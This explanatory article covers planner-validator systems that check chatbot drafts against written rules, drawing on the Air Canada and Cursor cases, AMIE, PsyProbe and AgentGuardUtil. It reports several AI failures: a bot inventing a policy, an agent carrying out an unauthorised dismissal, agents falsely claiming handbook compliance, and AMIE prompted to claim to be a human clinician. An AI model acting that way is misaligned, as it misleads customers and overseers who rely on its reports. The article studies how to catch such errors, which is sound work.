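# Planner-validator systems for language-model replies: checking drafts against rules before they are sent

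## What is a planner-validator system, and what problem does it address?

A planner-validator system is a chatbot or other language-model service that checks draft replies against written rules before sending them to the user. The planner first determines what the reply should do or contain, and the model then writes a draft. A validator, which may be ordinary software or another language model, checks the draft against rules such as "give no individual diagnosis" or "state only fees found in the help articles". If the draft passes, the system sends it to the user; otherwise, the system repairs it, blocks it or hands the conversation to a person. The design suits services in which a wrong sentence can cost somebody money, and customer service is the usual example.

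In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot's reply, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply also linked to an Air Canada page that ruled out the discount after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets for C$1,630.36, applied for the discount and did not get it. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information its chatbot gave. In the small-claims ruling *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. The trade press still treats the ruling as the point when the legal risk of chatbot errors became concrete, as in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

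Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of program its chatbot was, so the case settles who pays for a false policy but not how the false policy came about. The source is known in the case of Cursor, an AI coding tool. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reported that Cursor customers wrote to support because they kept getting logged out when they switched devices. A bot called "Sam" replied by email and blamed a new login policy that did not exist. A cofounder apologised on Reddit, but by then users were reporting that they had cancelled.

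The two errors need different checks. Air Canada's chatbot contradicted an existing page, so comparing the reply with that page would have revealed the conflict. Cursor's bot cited a policy that wasn't in any document, so a checker would have had to notice that the policy had no source.

### Why models break written rules

A language model writes a reply one fragment at a time. It computes which fragment is likely to come next from all the text it has been given, adds one, and repeats. That text includes the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and, in many service bots, documents fetched for the particular question. Intercom's *The Fin AI Engine™* explains that before the company's customer-service agent, Fin, has a model write an answer, software searches help articles, past conversations and customer data for relevant material and places it beside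 the customer's question.

A rule in the system prompt is therefore part of the model's input, like any other text in the conversation. It makes some continuations more likely and others less likely, often by a lot, but the basic process has no step that compares the finished reply with the rule.

Models obey rules less reliably as the number of rules grows. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, all of which a program could check, such as word counts and forbidden words. By 80 rules, no model produced a reply that obeyed all of them. Eighty is a lot for a support bot, but *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) found failures with far fewer. Three models followed a single instruction about 96% of the time. Given twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60% of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43% and GPT-5-mini 20%. Some instructions interfered with each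 other, and a careful rule-writer could avoid some of that interference. For Sonnet, the main cause was a requirement to use JSON, a rigid data format.

Models also follow rules less reliably as a conversation goes on. In a case from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later it recommended headphones at $349. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews a test of 50-turn conversations in which accuracy fell between the first turn and the last by more than 11% with a single constraint and by more than 38% with several at once. In a 2024 test from the same review, repeating every requirement at the end of the input raised the share that models obeyed by 22 points, so the models had evidently lost track of many rules they were able to follow.

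Some failures are harder to explain away because the model finds the rule and then acts against it. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 65 office tasks, each under a company handbook of 20 to 124 pages. The best of thirty configurations, Claude Fable 5 at its highest reasoning setting, met every requirement in 36.2% of trials. One handbook allowed a dismissal only with written authorisation from either of two named people. GPT-5.5 received a dismissal order from a vice-president who was neither. In one trial it searched for the authorisation, found none, and processed the dismissal anyway. The paper concludes that a handbook works on current models as "one more retrieved source whose influence decays with distance". The tasks involve filing tickets and sending emails, which is harder than answering a customer's question, so the pass rates do not carry over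 to chat. But nearly every failed trial ended with the agent confidently stating that it had followed the handbook. That finding probably does carry over, and it counts against the simplest remedy, which is to ask the model whether it complied.

Customer-service agents built on language models can also read a rule and then fail to follow it. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested agents on a complaint about an outage, under a policy that required them to offer a service credit before moving to a refund. In each of three set-ups, the agents retrieved the policy in all 30 trials, but they offered the credit in 20, 14 and 20 trials respectively.

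Sometimes a model has the rule but not the facts needed to apply it. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested such cases and found that putting the policy in the prompt cut violations in the risky cases from 95.3% to 40.7% (122 of 300). A validator that reads only the draft and the rules would have the same problem, so it also needs the customer's record.

In a second experiment, however, Eliav asked the models 5,760 questions about facts missing from the supplied text, and they invented no answers. When the text was very long, they tended to refuse to answer, which is unhelpful but doesn't give a customer a false policy. So a 2026 model with no refund date on file may well reply that it has none. Checking drafts is still worthwhile even if models rarely invent facts, because in a service with enough customers an occasional invention will reach someone.

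### One refund query, from plan to reply

A customer writes to an imaginary shoe shop: "I posted my boots back last week. When will I get my £84?" The shop's software fetches the order record and the returns article. The order record shows that the parcel arrived on Monday, that inspection is pending and that nobody has issued a refund. Under the returns article, staff inspect a return within ten working days of its arrival and refund the original card if the boots are unworn. One of the shop's rules is: "Give a refund date only if the order record contains one."

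The planner turns this into a short list that the customer never sees:

- confirm that the parcel arrived on Monday
- explain that inspection comes next and can take ten working days
- name the card as the destination of the money
- give no refund date, because the record has none

The model then writes a draft: "Thanks for sending the boots back! They reached us on Monday, and your £84 will be in your account by Friday." The arrival date is right. The refund promise is friendly and fluent but unsupported, since nobody has looked at the boots and the record doesn't mention Friday. The draft also departs from the model's own plan. This can happen because a plan is more text in the model's input, and a model can fail to follow it just as it can fail to follow a rule.

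The validator receives the draft together with the rule, the order record and the returns article. Its finding is specific: the second sentence promises a refund by Friday; the rule permits a date only if the record has one; the record has none, and inspection is pending. The system passes this finding back to the model, which writes a new version: "Thanks for sending the boots back. They reached us on Monday and are waiting for inspection, which can take up to ten working days from then. If they pass, we'll refund £84 to the card you paid with. I can't give you an exact date yet." The validator checks this version as well, finds nothing wrong and releases it. (Rewriting is one of several things a system can do with a failed draft.)

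The shop could instead handle the same query with a single prompt. It would put its rules, the record, the article and the customer's question into one input, and send the model's reply without checking it. The reply would arrive sooner and might be much the same as the repaired one. But it might also wrongly promise the money by Friday, and the customer would be the first to discover the mistake, when they checked their bank balance on Saturday.

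A model may get its replies right often enough without a validator that adding one is not worthwhile. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* advises developers to start with the simplest arrangement and add steps only when they demonstrably improve results, and it considers a single well-prepared call enough for many applications. There is some evidence that checking does improve results, even when the checker is no more capable than the model that wrote the draft. *PolicyGuard* (2026) gave three customer-service agents a verifier running on the same model as the agent and measured how often they completed an airline-booking task correctly in all four attempts. The scores rose by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points.

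Real systems loosely follow the shoe shop's outline. Intercom describes three phases for Fin. The first rewords an unclear query and checks whether a preset answer or procedure should handle it, which covers part of a planner's job. The second writes the reply. The third checks that the reply answers the question and that the company's own content supports it. If the reply doesn't meet the required standard, Fin tells the customer that it cannot answer and brings in human support. This is Intercom's account of its own product, and it gives no error rates for the third phase.

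OpenAI's *Developing Hallucination Guardrails* (2024), a tutorial for developers, contains a good example of a validator's instructions. The model receives the help articles, the conversation and the new reply, and scores each sentence 1 or 0 for factual accuracy, relevance and compliance with policy.

### Four outcomes, and a term to watch

Checking a draft has four possible outcomes, depending on whether the draft breaks a rule and whether the validator flags it. The shoe shop example can illustrate them.

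| | Validator releases the draft | Validator flags the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Draft is acceptable | Good draft released: the customer learns that the boots await inspection | Good draft blocked (a false block): the validator mistakes "up to ten working days" for a refund date |
| Draft breaks a rule | Bad draft missed (a missed error): the customer reads the promise of Friday | Bad draft caught: the promise of Friday goes back for rewriting |

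A validator's catch rate is the share of rule-breaking drafts that it flags, and its false-block rate is the share of acceptable drafts that it flags. Neither rate means much without the other, because a validator that flags every draft has a perfect catch rate but is useless.

Research papers on checking replies often use the term "false positive", which has two opposite meanings. In work on guardrails, a positive is a violation that the checker detects, so a false positive is good text that the checker blocks. Anthropic uses the term in this sense when it discusses screening for inappropriate content. In many papers on verifying answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, a positive is an answer that the verifier accepts, so a false positive is a wrong answer that gets through. A low false-positive rate can therefore mean either that few good replies are blocked or that few errors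 are missed, and the terms "false block" and "missed error" avoid this ambiguity.

The table also depends on somebody knowing which drafts are good, which is harder than it looks. OpenAI supplies a sample returns policy that gives dissatisfied customers a full refund within 30 days of ordering, and a sample reply that it labels accurate. The reply offers a full refund "because the shirt was ordered in the last 30 days", but neither the policy nor the conversation contains the order date. By the shoe shop's standard, that reply is as unsupported as the promise of Friday, yet if a strict validator flagged it, the results would count that as blocking a good answer.

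### Where the pattern came from, and its other names

A planner-validator system combines critique of a model's draft with a check before the reply reaches the user, drawing on work from 2022 and 2023. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) had a model criticise its own answers against written principles and rewrite them, then used the rewritten answers as training data. In *Self-Refine*, Madaan and colleagues (2023) had a model critique and rewrite its output while answering, with no further training. Also in 2023, the chip company Nvidia released NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit that lets developers program checks between a model and its users, including checks on what the model has written.

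Large vendors have since given the arrangement different names. OpenAI's tutorial of May 2024 calls the checker an output guardrail. Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer*, published in December 2024, describes a loop in which one model call writes and another evaluates. Google Cloud's *Choose a design pattern for your agentic AI system* calls the two parts a generator and a critic. Microsoft's *AI agent orchestration patterns* uses the term maker-checker loop, which comes from banking, where one employee enters a payment and another approves it.

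The names refer to slightly different designs. In Anthropic's and Microsoft's versions, the second model comments on the text so that the first can improve it. Google Cloud's critic can also reject the text outright, which a service must be able to do to keep a false policy from reaching a customer. None of the four names refers to planning. The closest design that includes it is what Anthropic calls prompt chaining, in which a model writes an outline, a check confirms that the outline meets certain criteria, and the model then writes the document.

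## What does a separate planning step do, and does it still help with stronger models?

In a service bot, a plan can include the aim of the turn, the facts the reply should use, the questions to ask the customer and the rules that apply. The shoe shop's plan contained no questions, because the order record already held everything the reply needed. If the shop couldn't find the order, the whole plan might be to ask for an order number. The plan can also be to have a person take over, if no reply from the bot would be adequate.

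In most designs, the software pastes the plan into the prompt for the drafting step. This helps because models cope badly with long lists of rules, and a plan can highlight the two that matter for this message out of the forty in the system prompt. The model may still stray from the plan, as it did in the shoe shop. A bad plan can also lead to a bad reply, since a drafting model instructed to promise Friday will probably do so.

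### AMIE's three calls for every message

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is a research system that interviews patients by text chat and recommends tests and treatments. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that makes three model calls in sequence each time the patient writes. The paper's supplement includes the prompts, which makes AMIE unusually easy to analyze.

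In the first call, the model plans the reply. It receives the conversation so far, a stored record of the patient, and a list of things to consider: whether it has the patient's medication and family history, whether it can tell the likely diagnosis from the alternatives, whether it has answered the patient's latest question, and whether there is any value in continuing the visit. It then lists at most five things the reply needs to do, such as asking about family history if that is relevant and missing.

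The second call drafts the reply. Its prompt contains the plan, an instruction to consider the plan closely, and general rules for the conversation. For example, the reply should ask no more than two or three questions at once, and should answer the patient's question before asking new ones.

The third call refines. The model receives its draft and a list of requirements, and makes "minor edits" until the draft meets them. It takes out anything that conflicts with the patient's record, questions the patient has already answered, and placeholders where a name should be. The prompt forbids new clinical recommendations at this stage, so the refine step can delete a repeated question but can't add a missing warning. Nor can it reject a draft. It always returns a reply, and the system always sends it. Compared with the shoe shop's validator, this is closer to a copy-editor. (A different version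 of AMIE, in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), has a separate guardrail agent that watches for individual medical advice.)

The refine step enforces whatever requirements its developers list. One of these requires the model to say, if asked, that it is a human clinician, presumably because patient actors in the study were not supposed to know whether they were talking to AMIE or a doctor. A public service would instead want the model to say that it is an AI.

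The stored record has three main parts: a summary of the patient, a list of probable diagnoses, and a management plan covering tests, treatment and follow-up. The agent that talks to the patient keeps the first two up to date. A second, slower agent produces the management plan. It writes up to five search queries and uses them to pick clinical guidelines, about six on average, from a collection of 627 documents. Meanwhile, it drafts four candidate plans without the guidelines. A final model call merges the four drafts into one plan, using the full text of the chosen guidelines, and adds citations.

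A full run of the slow agent takes around 80 seconds, but the patient gets a reply within a few seconds, so the talking agent works from the latest management plan available. In the journal's peer-review file for *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), a referee asks whether this could leave the record no longer matching the conversation. The authors concede that the plan can lag by a few turns, but add that it stays the same through most turns and that the talking agent always has the whole conversation available to correct it.

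AMIE has two kinds of plan. The list of up to five items is used for only one message. The management plan can last through three visits and shapes what the agent asks during them. A shop answering refund queries needs only the single-message kind.

### How much the structure added

In the main study, 21 primary care doctors and AMIE each handled 100 invented cases, played by actors over three visits. Specialists judged 95% of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, against 72% of the doctors'. This result doesn't show how much the planning step helped, because it compares AMIE with doctors rather than with a version of AMIE that had no planner. One referee asked whether the ability came from Google's underlying Gemini model or from the scaffolding around it.

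To separate the two, Liévin and colleagues ran an ablation, a test that removes parts of a system to see what each contributes. They tested all twelve combinations of three models and four set-ups, from a single prompt to the full system, on the 100 cases. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the patient and rated the 300 visits. The table gives the share of visits rated favourably for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither with extra medical training. "Chain" means the three calls plus the stored record, without the slow agent.

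| | 1.5 Flash, one prompt | 1.5 Flash, chain | 2.5 Flash, one prompt | 2.5 Flash, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 82.7% | 95.0% | 96.3% |
| Asks about medication | 90.7% | 94.0% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Confirms that the patient understands | 62.7% | 75.7% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Monitors and adjusts treatment | 67.0% | 82.0% | 91.3% | 96.3% |
| Suggests an appropriate management plan | 77.7% | 82.0% | 95.0% | 94.7% |

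On the older model, the chain helped with nearly everything, most of all with taking a history. On the newer one, the paper reports "little to no improvement", and most of the figures support this. But with the chain, the visits in which Gemini 2.5 Flash failed to confirm the patient's understanding fell from 34 to 11 out of 300, and the visits with poor monitoring fell from 26 to 11. A model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, so a small difference in percentages can mean a large cut in the remaining failures. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that stronger models don't need the scaffolding.

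Still, changing the model helped more than changing the structure. Replacing the single prompt with the chain on Gemini 1.5 Flash raised the family-history score by 18 points, while keeping the single prompt and switching to Gemini 2.5 Flash raised it by 31.

There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. In a third of the combinations, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated conversations in which it had played the patient. On the history-taking scale, a score of three out of five counted as favourable. According to the supplement, automated raters tend to prefer machine-written plans. Human specialists might have found differences, in either direction, that the automated rater missed.

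The ablation also never tests the planning call without the refine call, or the reverse, so the results can't show which of them helped the older model or whether either has no effect on the newer one. The refine step mainly removes repeated questions, contradictions and clumsy wording, but the scales mostly measure interviewing and clinical judgement, so the step could work well and barely change the scores. Similarly, adding the slow agent to the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash left the score for appropriate management plans about the same (93.7%), but the rater ignored the use of guidelines, which is the slow agent's main purpose.

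### PsyProbe, with the planner taken out

*PsyProbe* (Park, Kang and colleagues, 2026), a counselling system from Seoul National University, comes closer to isolating the planner's effect. It is built for the early phase of counselling, when the counsellor is trying to understand the problem rather than solve it. The system first extracts a structured picture of the client from each message, including the presenting difficulty, what triggered it, what keeps it going and what protects the client.

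The planner then chooses two speech acts from a list of eight, which includes reflecting the client's words back, asking an open question, affirming and advising. For each act, it writes a goal, the points to cover and style hints. For an open question, the goal might be to find out how the problem affects daily life, with a reminder to avoid judgmental interpretations.

Another component looks for missing information about the client and suggests questions to fill the gaps. The model drafts a reply of two to four sentences. A critic compares the draft with the client's last message and with recent replies, then decides whether to keep, replace or remove the draft's question, or to add one.

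Park and colleagues removed components in turn and measured how closely the system's replies matched a human counsellor's replies to the same messages. One of their measures, ROUGE-1, counts shared words on a scale from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o, the system scored 0.228 both with and without its planner, while a single prompt scored 0.213. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, removing the planner lowered the score slightly, from 0.210 to 0.205. Removing both the critic and the question-suggester lowered the score to 0.222 with GPT-4o and 0.195 with Haiku. Because these two were removed together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from losing the critic.

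This measure is a poor test of the planner, even though its results make the planner look dispensable. The authors point out that two good counsellors can answer the same client in quite different words. A planner might also change the purpose of a reply while barely changing the word count. Human ratings differed much more. A certified counsellor scored the full system's grasp of the client's core issue at 3.37 out of 5, against 1.15 for plain GPT-4o. Questions made up 82% of the full system's utterances, compared with 26% for GPT-4o and 83% for human counsellors. However, those ratings compare only the whole system with a single prompt, which asked for empathy and unconditional regard. Telling GPT-4o to ask more questions might have closed some of the gap, but none of the reported comparisons tested this.

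### When the plan itself is impossible

Planning is hard to test in conversation because there is rarely one right thing to say. It is easier to test on puzzles with fixed rules. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, October 2026) used 50 tasks written in plain English, such as assigning hospital patients to suitable beds or moving parcels between cities. Software checked every step of every plan against a formal model of the task that the language model never saw, so the results didn't depend on a judge's opinion.

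One study tested six ways of prompting four models. The one most like a planner, Plan-and-Solve, has the model list a few subgoals before it writes the detailed plan. This doubled the number of tokens used, the text fragments that providers bill for. Success on the 40 solvable tasks rose from 57.5% to 75% for GPT-4o and from 45% to 65% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, but fell slightly for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. With so few tasks, none of the gains were statistically significant after the study's correction, though they may be real.

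Tree of Thoughts, which has a model try several continuations of a plan and score each one, used about 22 times as many tokens as a direct prompt and lowered success for three of the four models. According to the paper's conclusion, the most expensive strategies increased costs by up to 20 to 30 times without raising average success.

In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained a step that the rules made impossible, depending on the method. They also tested agents that acted one step at a time, some with a critic, which was a second call to the same model with the same history. The critic barely changed the share of runs that ended in an impossible step, at 66% against 67% without it. They still strongly advise developers to use validators that block impossible actions. Such a validator would check a proposed action against the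 actual state of the world, whereas the critic had only the agent's beliefs about that state. They leave open whether an agent would find a better action once a validator had blocked the first.

These results also suggest that planning does not always help weaker models more. The weaker model gained more in AMIE's ablation, but here the stronger model in each pair gained more from Plan-and-Solve. GPT-4o gained 17.5 points and GPT-4o-mini gained 5, while Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 20 and Flash-Lite lost slightly. Perhaps planning helps most when a model is good enough to write and follow a useful plan but would not do so unprompted. That would fit both studies, though neither tested it. All four models here date from 2024 or early 2025 and do no extended reasoning before they answer. They were chosen for that reason, since models trained for long reasoning "internalise part of what these methods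 externalise".

### Checking a plan and checking a draft

A system can check the plan, the draft or both, and the two checks catch different errors. If the shoe shop's planner had written "promise the refund by Friday", a check on the plan would have stopped the error before the model wrote the reply. But the shop's plan was correct and the draft departed from it, so a system that checked only the plan would have sent the customer the false promise.

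In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured what a plan check does on its own. Their agents complete tasks by calling software tools, and a call is valid if the tool exists, the inputs fit and the current state allows it. For example, an agent makes an invalid call if it tries to delete a contact using a phone number when the tool requires an identifier. If the agent then looks up the identifier and deletes the contact, a test that checks only the outcome would count this as a clean success.

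In Rezaeian and colleagues' Dual-Loop design, a planner proposes a sequence of steps and a second model looks for missing tools, unmet conditions and information that the agent won't have yet. If the second model finds a fault, the planner revises the plan, producing at most five plans. The agent then acts on the approved plan without further checks. Rezaeian and colleagues compared this design with three simpler set-ups. The table gives their results for GPT-5.4, at a high reasoning setting, on 200 function-calling tasks and on 164 airline and retail tasks with a simulated customer.

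| | Function calling: every call valid | Function calling: task completed | Airline and retail: every call valid | Airline and retail: task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 69% | 61% | 95% | 43% |
| Plan written, agent free to ignore it | 78% | 78% | 94% | 46% |
| Plan imposed, unchecked | 47% | 94% | 93% | 51% |
| Plan imposed after a check (Dual-Loop) | 94% | 94% | 93% | 46% |

On the function-calling tasks, imposing a plan raised a strong 2026 model's completion rate from 61% to 94%, a gain of 33 points. Weaker models gained more, with increases of 41 points for GPT-4.1 and 47 for Llama 4 Maverick. The benefit therefore shrinks as models improve, but on these tasks it was still large for the stronger model.

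The plan check then raised the share of runs with no invalid call from 47% to 94% but didn't change the completion rate. How much that improvement matters depends on the harm an invalid call does. In a test environment, the tool rejects the call and the agent tries again, but a customer who has read a false refund date can't reject it in the same way, and a later correction doesn't undo the message.

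Even with the plan check, 12 of the 200 runs contained an invalid call. The checker can miss a flaw in a plan, and an agent can depart from a sound plan. Only a check on each action, or on each draft in a chat service, would catch those departures.

The benefit disappeared on the airline and retail tasks, which are closer to customer service. The differences between the four set-ups there are small enough to be due to chance. In a follow-up on the same tasks, a GPT-5.4 checker with up to five attempts added about 177 seconds of model time per task and made no clear difference to the share of fully valid runs. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that a customer's answers can make a plan out of date before the agent has finished carrying it out. They haven't tested this explanation, but it is plausible, and it favours making a new short plan for each message, as AMIE does, over committing to one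 long plan at the start.

### Could one reasoning model do the whole job?

The rival view is that the model should plan and check its reply as part of its own reasoning. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before it answers, where it can list what the customer needs, recall the relevant rules, draft a reply and correct it. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, was an early attempt to train models to do this with safety rules. OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety specifications and trained them to reason through the relevant parts before answering, so the prompt did not need to include the text. Planning and checking inside the model takes one call instead of three and leaves no stored plan to become outdated.

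Results from later models partly support this view. Without a separate plan, GPT-5.4 made only valid calls in 95% of runs on the airline and retail tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before it answers, took nearly as good a medical history with one prompt as with AMIE's chain. But in the function-calling tests, an explicit plan helped GPT-5.4 a great deal at a high reasoning setting. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow its rules. In the office-handbook tests by Panavas and colleagues, the best model failed most of its trials even at its highest reasoning setting.

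Defenders of separate steps also argue that, whatever the effect on scores, an operator can inspect and change a separate step without retraining anything. AMIE's guidelines, for example, are ordinary documents. As Liévin and colleagues note, a clinic in a poorer country could replace the British guidelines with the World Health Organization's, and a health system facing a drug shortage could revise the guidance. Rules a model learned in training are much harder to replace, which is a problem for a shop that changes its returns policy and can't wait for a new model.

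Written rules are easier to change than trained-in ones, but this doesn't favour a separate planning step, because an operator can also put the rules in a reasoning model's prompt and edit them there. Separate calls for planning and drafting do let other software step in between them. The operator can log the plan, compare it with the order record, or stop before the model writes a reply. When the model does both in one call, the operator may see only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it.

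Reading only the plan would have led a reviewer to pass a bad answer in the shoe shop example, and it can also lead a reviewer to mark down a good one. In one AMIE case, the model's intermediate reasoning proposed teaching a patient with depression the warning signs of heart attack and stroke, which were irrelevant to the case. The error did not reach the final management plan, but a reviewer who read only the reasoning would have penalized the answer for it. A referee asked in the peer-review file how often such errors occur, and the published paper leaves a full count to future work.

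A fixed format makes plans easier to inspect. Google's software restricts each fragment of text that AMIE's slow agent writes, so that every management plan has the same fields and can cite only guidelines the system retrieved. A cited guideline still may not support the recommendation beside it, and Liévin and colleagues suggest adding a component to check this while the system runs.

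## Which rules can ordinary software check?

Ordinary software can ensure that AMIE cites only retrieved guidelines by comparing its citations with a list, which gives the same result every time. It can't judge whether a guideline supports the advice beside it, because that would require understanding both texts.

*Policy as Code* (Matveev, 2026) sorts rules by whether they are "deterministic given grounded facts", meaning that the verdict follows mechanically once the software has the facts. Rules that meet this test can become code, while those that depend on interpreting what the user meant stay in the model's prompt.

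The shoe shop's rule, "Give a refund date only if the order record contains one", requires two checks. Software can easily check whether the record contains a refund date. Finding one in the draft is harder, because a search for weekdays would catch "by Friday" but miss "before the weekend" and wrongly flag "They reached us on Monday".

### Words, numbers and claims

The simplest code checks need only the draft. They can measure its length, confirm its format, compare a field with a list of allowed values, or search for banned or required phrases. A search for banned phrases can block acceptable drafts because it ignores context. For example, a shop that bans the word "guarantee" also blocks "we can't guarantee a date". Required phrases are easier to enforce, since software can add whatever is missing. Matveev's system, an assistant for drivers, must mention toll roads on a route and warn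 about large temperature differences between zones of the car. The software keeps a list of the notices that are due and appends any that the model left out.

Software that has access to the source data can also check whether each number in a draft appears in the order record or the help articles. This check would pass the shoe shop's £84 and flag an invented £94. But a number can appear in the sources and still be wrong in the reply. The returns article allows ten working days for inspection, so a draft promising the refund itself within ten working days would also pass. The check can also block a correct reply. If a customer returns boots for £84 and sandals for £40, the total of £124 may not appear in either source, in which case the check will flag it unless someone has written code to add up the prices.

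A reply can also claim that the system has done something. "I've issued your refund" is true only if the bot called the refund tool and the call succeeded, and software can check both in the system's log. The language is again the hard part, because the check has to recognise every way of saying that a refund has been issued.

### AgentGuardUtil and the four windows

Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026), in *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, combine checks like these in AgentGuardUtil, an in-car assistant. They entered it in a contest based on CAR-bench, a test in which a language model plays the driver. The assistant has 58 tools for functions such as windows, lights and navigation, and must follow 19 written policies. Each draft can contain a spoken reply, tool calls or both, and the system holds it until the checks finish.

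One policy covers the air conditioning. When the assistant turns it on, it must also close any window that is open more than 20%. At the start of the first conversation under a given policy text, a language model compiles the text into separate rules. Each rule has a type (there are seven, including prohibitions, disclosures and actions that need the driver's confirmation), a list of tools that trigger it, and a requirement. A second pass then turns rules that depend on the state of the car into a form that software can run. For the air-conditioning rule, this form has five parts:

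| Part | Air-conditioning rule |
|---|---|
| Tool to read from | Window positions |
| Values to examine | The position of each window |
| Comparison | Greater than |
| Threshold | 20 |
| Action owed for each match | Close that window |

The compiler compares the action with the definitions of the car's real tools. If the tool wouldn't accept the action's inputs, the compiler drops the executable form, and the rule can then produce only advisory findings. The system stores the compiled rules and reuses them until the policy text changes.

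Suppose the driver asks for air conditioning, and the draft contains one call to switch it on. The assistant has already read the window positions. The driver's window is 25% open, the passenger's is fully open, and the two rear windows are at 0% and 10%. The rule engine first works out what state the car would be in after the draft's actions. It starts from the latest reading and applies, in order, everything the assistant has done since and everything the draft proposes. Switching on the air conditioning moves no windows, so the projected positions are still 25, 100, 0 and 10.

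The engine then compares each window's position with the limit of 20 and finds two above it. It excludes any closing actions that the assistant has already performed or included in the draft, but here there are none. It returns two exact tool calls, one to close the driver's window and one to close the passenger's, along with the evidence that the driver's window is at 25 and the limit is 20. The model only has to copy these calls into its next draft. The projected positions are then 0, 0, 0 and 10, and no further action is required.

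Checking the projected state catches violations that the draft itself would create. Suppose all four windows are shut, and the draft turns on the air conditioning and opens every window to 50%. A check on the current state would find nothing wrong, but the engine projects each window at 50% and returns a call to close them. Another check looks for unnecessary actions, such as closing all four windows when only two are over the limit. If the engine can't predict what an action will do, or the action has failed, it marks the affected values as unknown.

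AgentGuardUtil is close to the kind of validator that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommended, but for its executable rules, it also supplies the missing action instead of leaving the model to find it.

Another 25 fixed checks supplement the engine. One compares every identifier in a tool call with the identifiers that earlier tools returned, so the assistant can't make up a location code when it routes the car. Another rejects a call to open the window "FRONT", because the tool lists no window by that name. A third blocks the air conditioning until the assistant has read the window positions, which the engine needs for its comparison. Other checks send a draft back if it says "I have closed all windows" when the assistant made no call to close them, or if it refuses to check the rear window when the assistant never tried.

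### Hard and advisory findings

The checks produce hard and advisory findings. A hard finding rests on something the software can establish for certain, and it always sends the draft back for revision. An advisory finding flags a possible problem. A second language model, the critic, checks each advisory finding against the transcript and the tool definitions, then confirms or discards it. The critic can't add findings or overrule hard ones.

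These limits exist because a model's verdict can change from one run to the next. If the critic could overrule the engine, it could release a draft that leaves the passenger's window wide open, even though the software had established the violation. It might also send back good drafts for reasons no check had found if it could raise any objection. Even with the limits, the critic can confirm a suspicion that was wrong, and the model will then revise a draft that was fine. Bouchekir and colleagues therefore go slightly too far when they conclude that a bad verdict from the critic can cause only a missed advisory finding, "never a spurious correction".

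Even a hard finding doesn't guarantee that the final reply complies, because the system allows only a limited number of revisions. If hard findings remain after the last round, a model, possibly a stronger one, makes one more attempt, and the system releases the result without checking it again. Bad drafts can also get through when a check crashes, because a crashed check returns no findings. Bouchekir and colleagues chose this so that a broken check could never block a good draft.

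### One more task, or four

The contest's hidden set had 30 tasks, and each system attempted every task three times. The organisers also ran a model with no added checks as a baseline.

| | AgentGuardUtil | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that succeeded in all three trials | 16 of 30 (53.3%) | 15 of 30 (50.0%) |
| Tasks that succeeded in at least one trial | 24 of 30 (80.0%) | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
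| Successful trials | 60 of 90 (66.7%) | 54 of 90 (60.0%) |

AgentGuardUtil gained one task on the strict score and four on the lenient one. The contest ranked entries by the strict score because a driver needs an assistant that works every time. AgentGuardUtil shared ninth to eleventh place among 21 entries. It completed eight tasks in some trials but not all. Bouchekir and colleagues explain that the model writes a different draft on each attempt, and that the checks find no errors when no compiled rule covers the task.

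With the checks, a trial used 362,000 tokens, against 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2. Bouchekir and colleagues say that entries that used more tokens did not score better, although the correlation they give, 0.435, is moderately positive.

The checks may not have produced even the one-task gain. AgentGuardUtil ran on Claude Opus 4.8. In *TRACE*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), who won the same contest, list a baseline with identical scores and identify its model as GPT-5.6-Sol. The comparison therefore sets one company's model with checks against another company's model without them. Changing the model can easily move the score by more than one task in thirty. On the public tasks, CAR-bench lists strict scores of 58% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 53% for GPT-5.2, both without added checks.

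Running Opus 4.8 on the same 30 tasks with the checks switched off would show their effect, but Bouchekir and colleagues report no such ablation. The checks may have raised the score by several tasks or lowered it. The results also don't show whether the rule engine, the other 25 checks or the critic had the most effect. Even if both systems in the comparison had used the same model, a difference of one task could be luck.

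The breakdown by type of task, with ten tasks of each type, is more informative. Base tasks are ordinary requests. In hallucination tasks, the organisers have removed a tool, an input or a result, and the assistant should admit that it can't do what the driver wants. In disambiguation tasks, the request is ambiguous, and the assistant should ask for clarification only if it can't work out the meaning itself.

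| AgentGuardUtil | All three trials | At least one trial | Successful trials |
|---|---|---|---|
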